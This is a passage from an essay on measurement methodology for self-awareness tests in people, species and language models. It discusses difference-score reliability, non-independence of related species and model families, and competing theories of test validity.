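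Researchers can subtract each subject's score on the other-directed task from its score on the self-directed one and correlate the difference with intelligence. If the original correlation comes from contamination, the effect of intelligence should largely cancel out. A remaining correlation would support dependence, because more intelligent subjects would have an advantage specific to the self. But the two tasks have to be equally difficult, since a harder self-directed task may separate subjects by intelligence more sharply just because it is harder.

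Difference scores are also noisy. When both versions have the same spread of scores,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation between versions) ÷ (1 − correlation between versions)

If two versions of a test each have a reliability of .80 and their scores correlate at .60, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only .50. If they correlate at .70, it falls to .33. Matching the general demands of the two versions more closely tends to raise the correlation, which makes the difference less reliable for ranking subjects. This is less of a problem if the question is only whether subjects do better on one version on average.

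### Individuals, species and AI models

Even a well-designed study can fail to answer its question if it compares the wrong units, such as people instead of species. A correlation across people can indicate whether more intelligent people tend to be more self-aware. Across species, it can indicate whether the two abilities tend to evolve together, and across language models, whether the methods that improve one ability also improve the other. These correlations can differ widely. Nearly all healthy adults recognise themselves in a mirror, so self-recognition can hardly correlate with intelligence among them, but it could still correlate strongly with intelligence across species.

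The causal diagram may also differ for language models. A model's general capability score reflects its size, training data and post-training, any of which might also affect its awareness score in ways that don't depend on general capability. For example, training on text about AI could improve a model's answers about itself without making it better at science questions. Controlling for capability would not remove that effect.

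Related species are not independent data points, because they inherited many of their traits from the same ancestors. Suppose four species of great ape pass a mirror test and solve a difficult puzzle, while six species of monkey fail at both. If the species were independent, a perfect match would occur by chance only one time in 210. But if both abilities first appeared in a common ancestor of the apes, they may have coincided by chance just once, and the four species inherited both. An elephant that passes both tests adds more evidence than a fifth ape would, because the ancestors of elephants and apes separated long before the apes separated from one another.

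Language models from one family may share training data, architecture and post-training methods. Some entries in a benchmark are even closer relatives, such as the versions of one model with and without step-by-step reasoning in AwarenessBench. A rough formula for the number of independent models that a sample is worth is

effective number = number of models ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

where m is the number of models in each family, and a and b are the shares of the variance in the two scores that lie between families. Suppose researchers test 40 models in eight families of five, and 80% of the variance in both awareness and capability lies between families. The effective number is 40 ÷ 3.56, or about 11. If awareness and capability correlate at .50, a calculation that treats the models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about .22 to .70. With 11 independent models, it would be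 about −.13 to .84, which includes zero.

Comparing models within each family removes some of this problem, because it no longer matters that one developer's models score higher on everything. But the larger models in a family usually do better on most tests, so a correlation within families can still come from size. Giving the 40 models another hundred tests would not help, because it adds no independent models.

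### What makes a test valid

Psychologists also disagree about what validity is, and this affects how much a correlation with intelligence matters. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of lawful relations that connect it with other constructs and with things researchers can observe. In their example, if a test measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should correlate with sweating under threat of failure and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career aims.

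A researcher who takes this approach to self-awareness should state in advance how strongly the test should correlate with intelligence. If the theory predicts a correlation of .50, observing .50 supports the test, and observing zero would be a problem. Cronbach and Meehl also explain that critics may remain unconvinced because they define the trait differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers who disagree about whether self-awareness depends on intelligence may likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same correlation. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists test their measures against such a network.

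Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends that researchers studying language models specify the nomological network first, then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, combine these into capability scores, and check whether the scores correlate as expected. Freiesleben's example is reasoning, which has an established place in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory includes a general factor that explains why different abilities correlate, so a correlation between reasoning and working memory is expected rather than a sign of contamination.

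Self-awareness has no comparably well-tested network. Freiesleben's check for discriminant validity is also hard to pass, because it requires near-zero correlations with theoretically distinct abilities. A reasoning test, for example, should barely correlate with emotional intelligence. Across language models, however, benchmarks on quite different subjects often correlate above .50. A realistic network would have to predict how much more closely self-awareness tests should correlate with one another than with other tests.

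When scores conflict with theory, researchers can blame either the test or the theory. Freiesleben thinks they should usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. This is good advice for self-awareness tests too, since someone who revises the theory after every disappointing result can defend any test.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading is unfairly hard for poor readers. But if the aim is to predict performance in a job that also requires reading, the reading demand is relevant. Messick admits that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, yet be part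 of a broader construct that educators call mathematical power.

On this approach, researchers have to say what they want to conclude from a self-awareness score. If they want to conclude that a model can warn its users when it is likely to be wrong, it may not matter that general capability contributes to the warnings, as long as the warnings are accurate. That contribution matters a great deal if they want to conclude that the model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Messick also describes the opposite danger, construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Removing everything related to intelligence from a self-awareness score could cause this.

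Michael Kane later refined Messick's approach into one where researchers examine the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in deciding what a complex construct means, and notes that Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. The objection seems right for self-awareness, because one can't judge whether the evidence justifies calling a model self-aware without first deciding whether self-awareness includes general representational ability.

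Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the emphasis on relations between constructs. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a self-awareness test could be valid despite a correlation of .90 with intelligence, if intelligence produces self-awareness and self-awareness produces the scores. Two self-awareness tests that agreed perfectly would both be invalid if only eagerness caused the differences in their scores. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

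Concept injection comes closer to this than most research on self-awareness, because Lindsey changed a model's internal state and observed its report. It still doesn't meet the definition's requirements for ranking models. An injection can show that a change within one model changes that model's answer, but two models' scores might differ because one more readily reports anything unusual.

Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, and because research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours. The objection has less force against narrow claims about self-awareness, such as the claim that a model can detect a change in its own activations. Researchers can investigate whether a specific mechanism does this without settling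 whether the model is self-aware in general.

Borsboom and colleagues have also argued that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that any real causal structure should produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. That is true, but contamination and dependence can produce the same correlations, so researchers who found them still would not know whether to control for intelligence. They would need experiments to decide, and neither Messick nor Cronbach and Meehl would object. Messick thought that studying how scores respond to experimental treatments was probably more illuminating than studying patterns of correlations, and that directly studying the processes behind people's answers might be the most illuminating of all.
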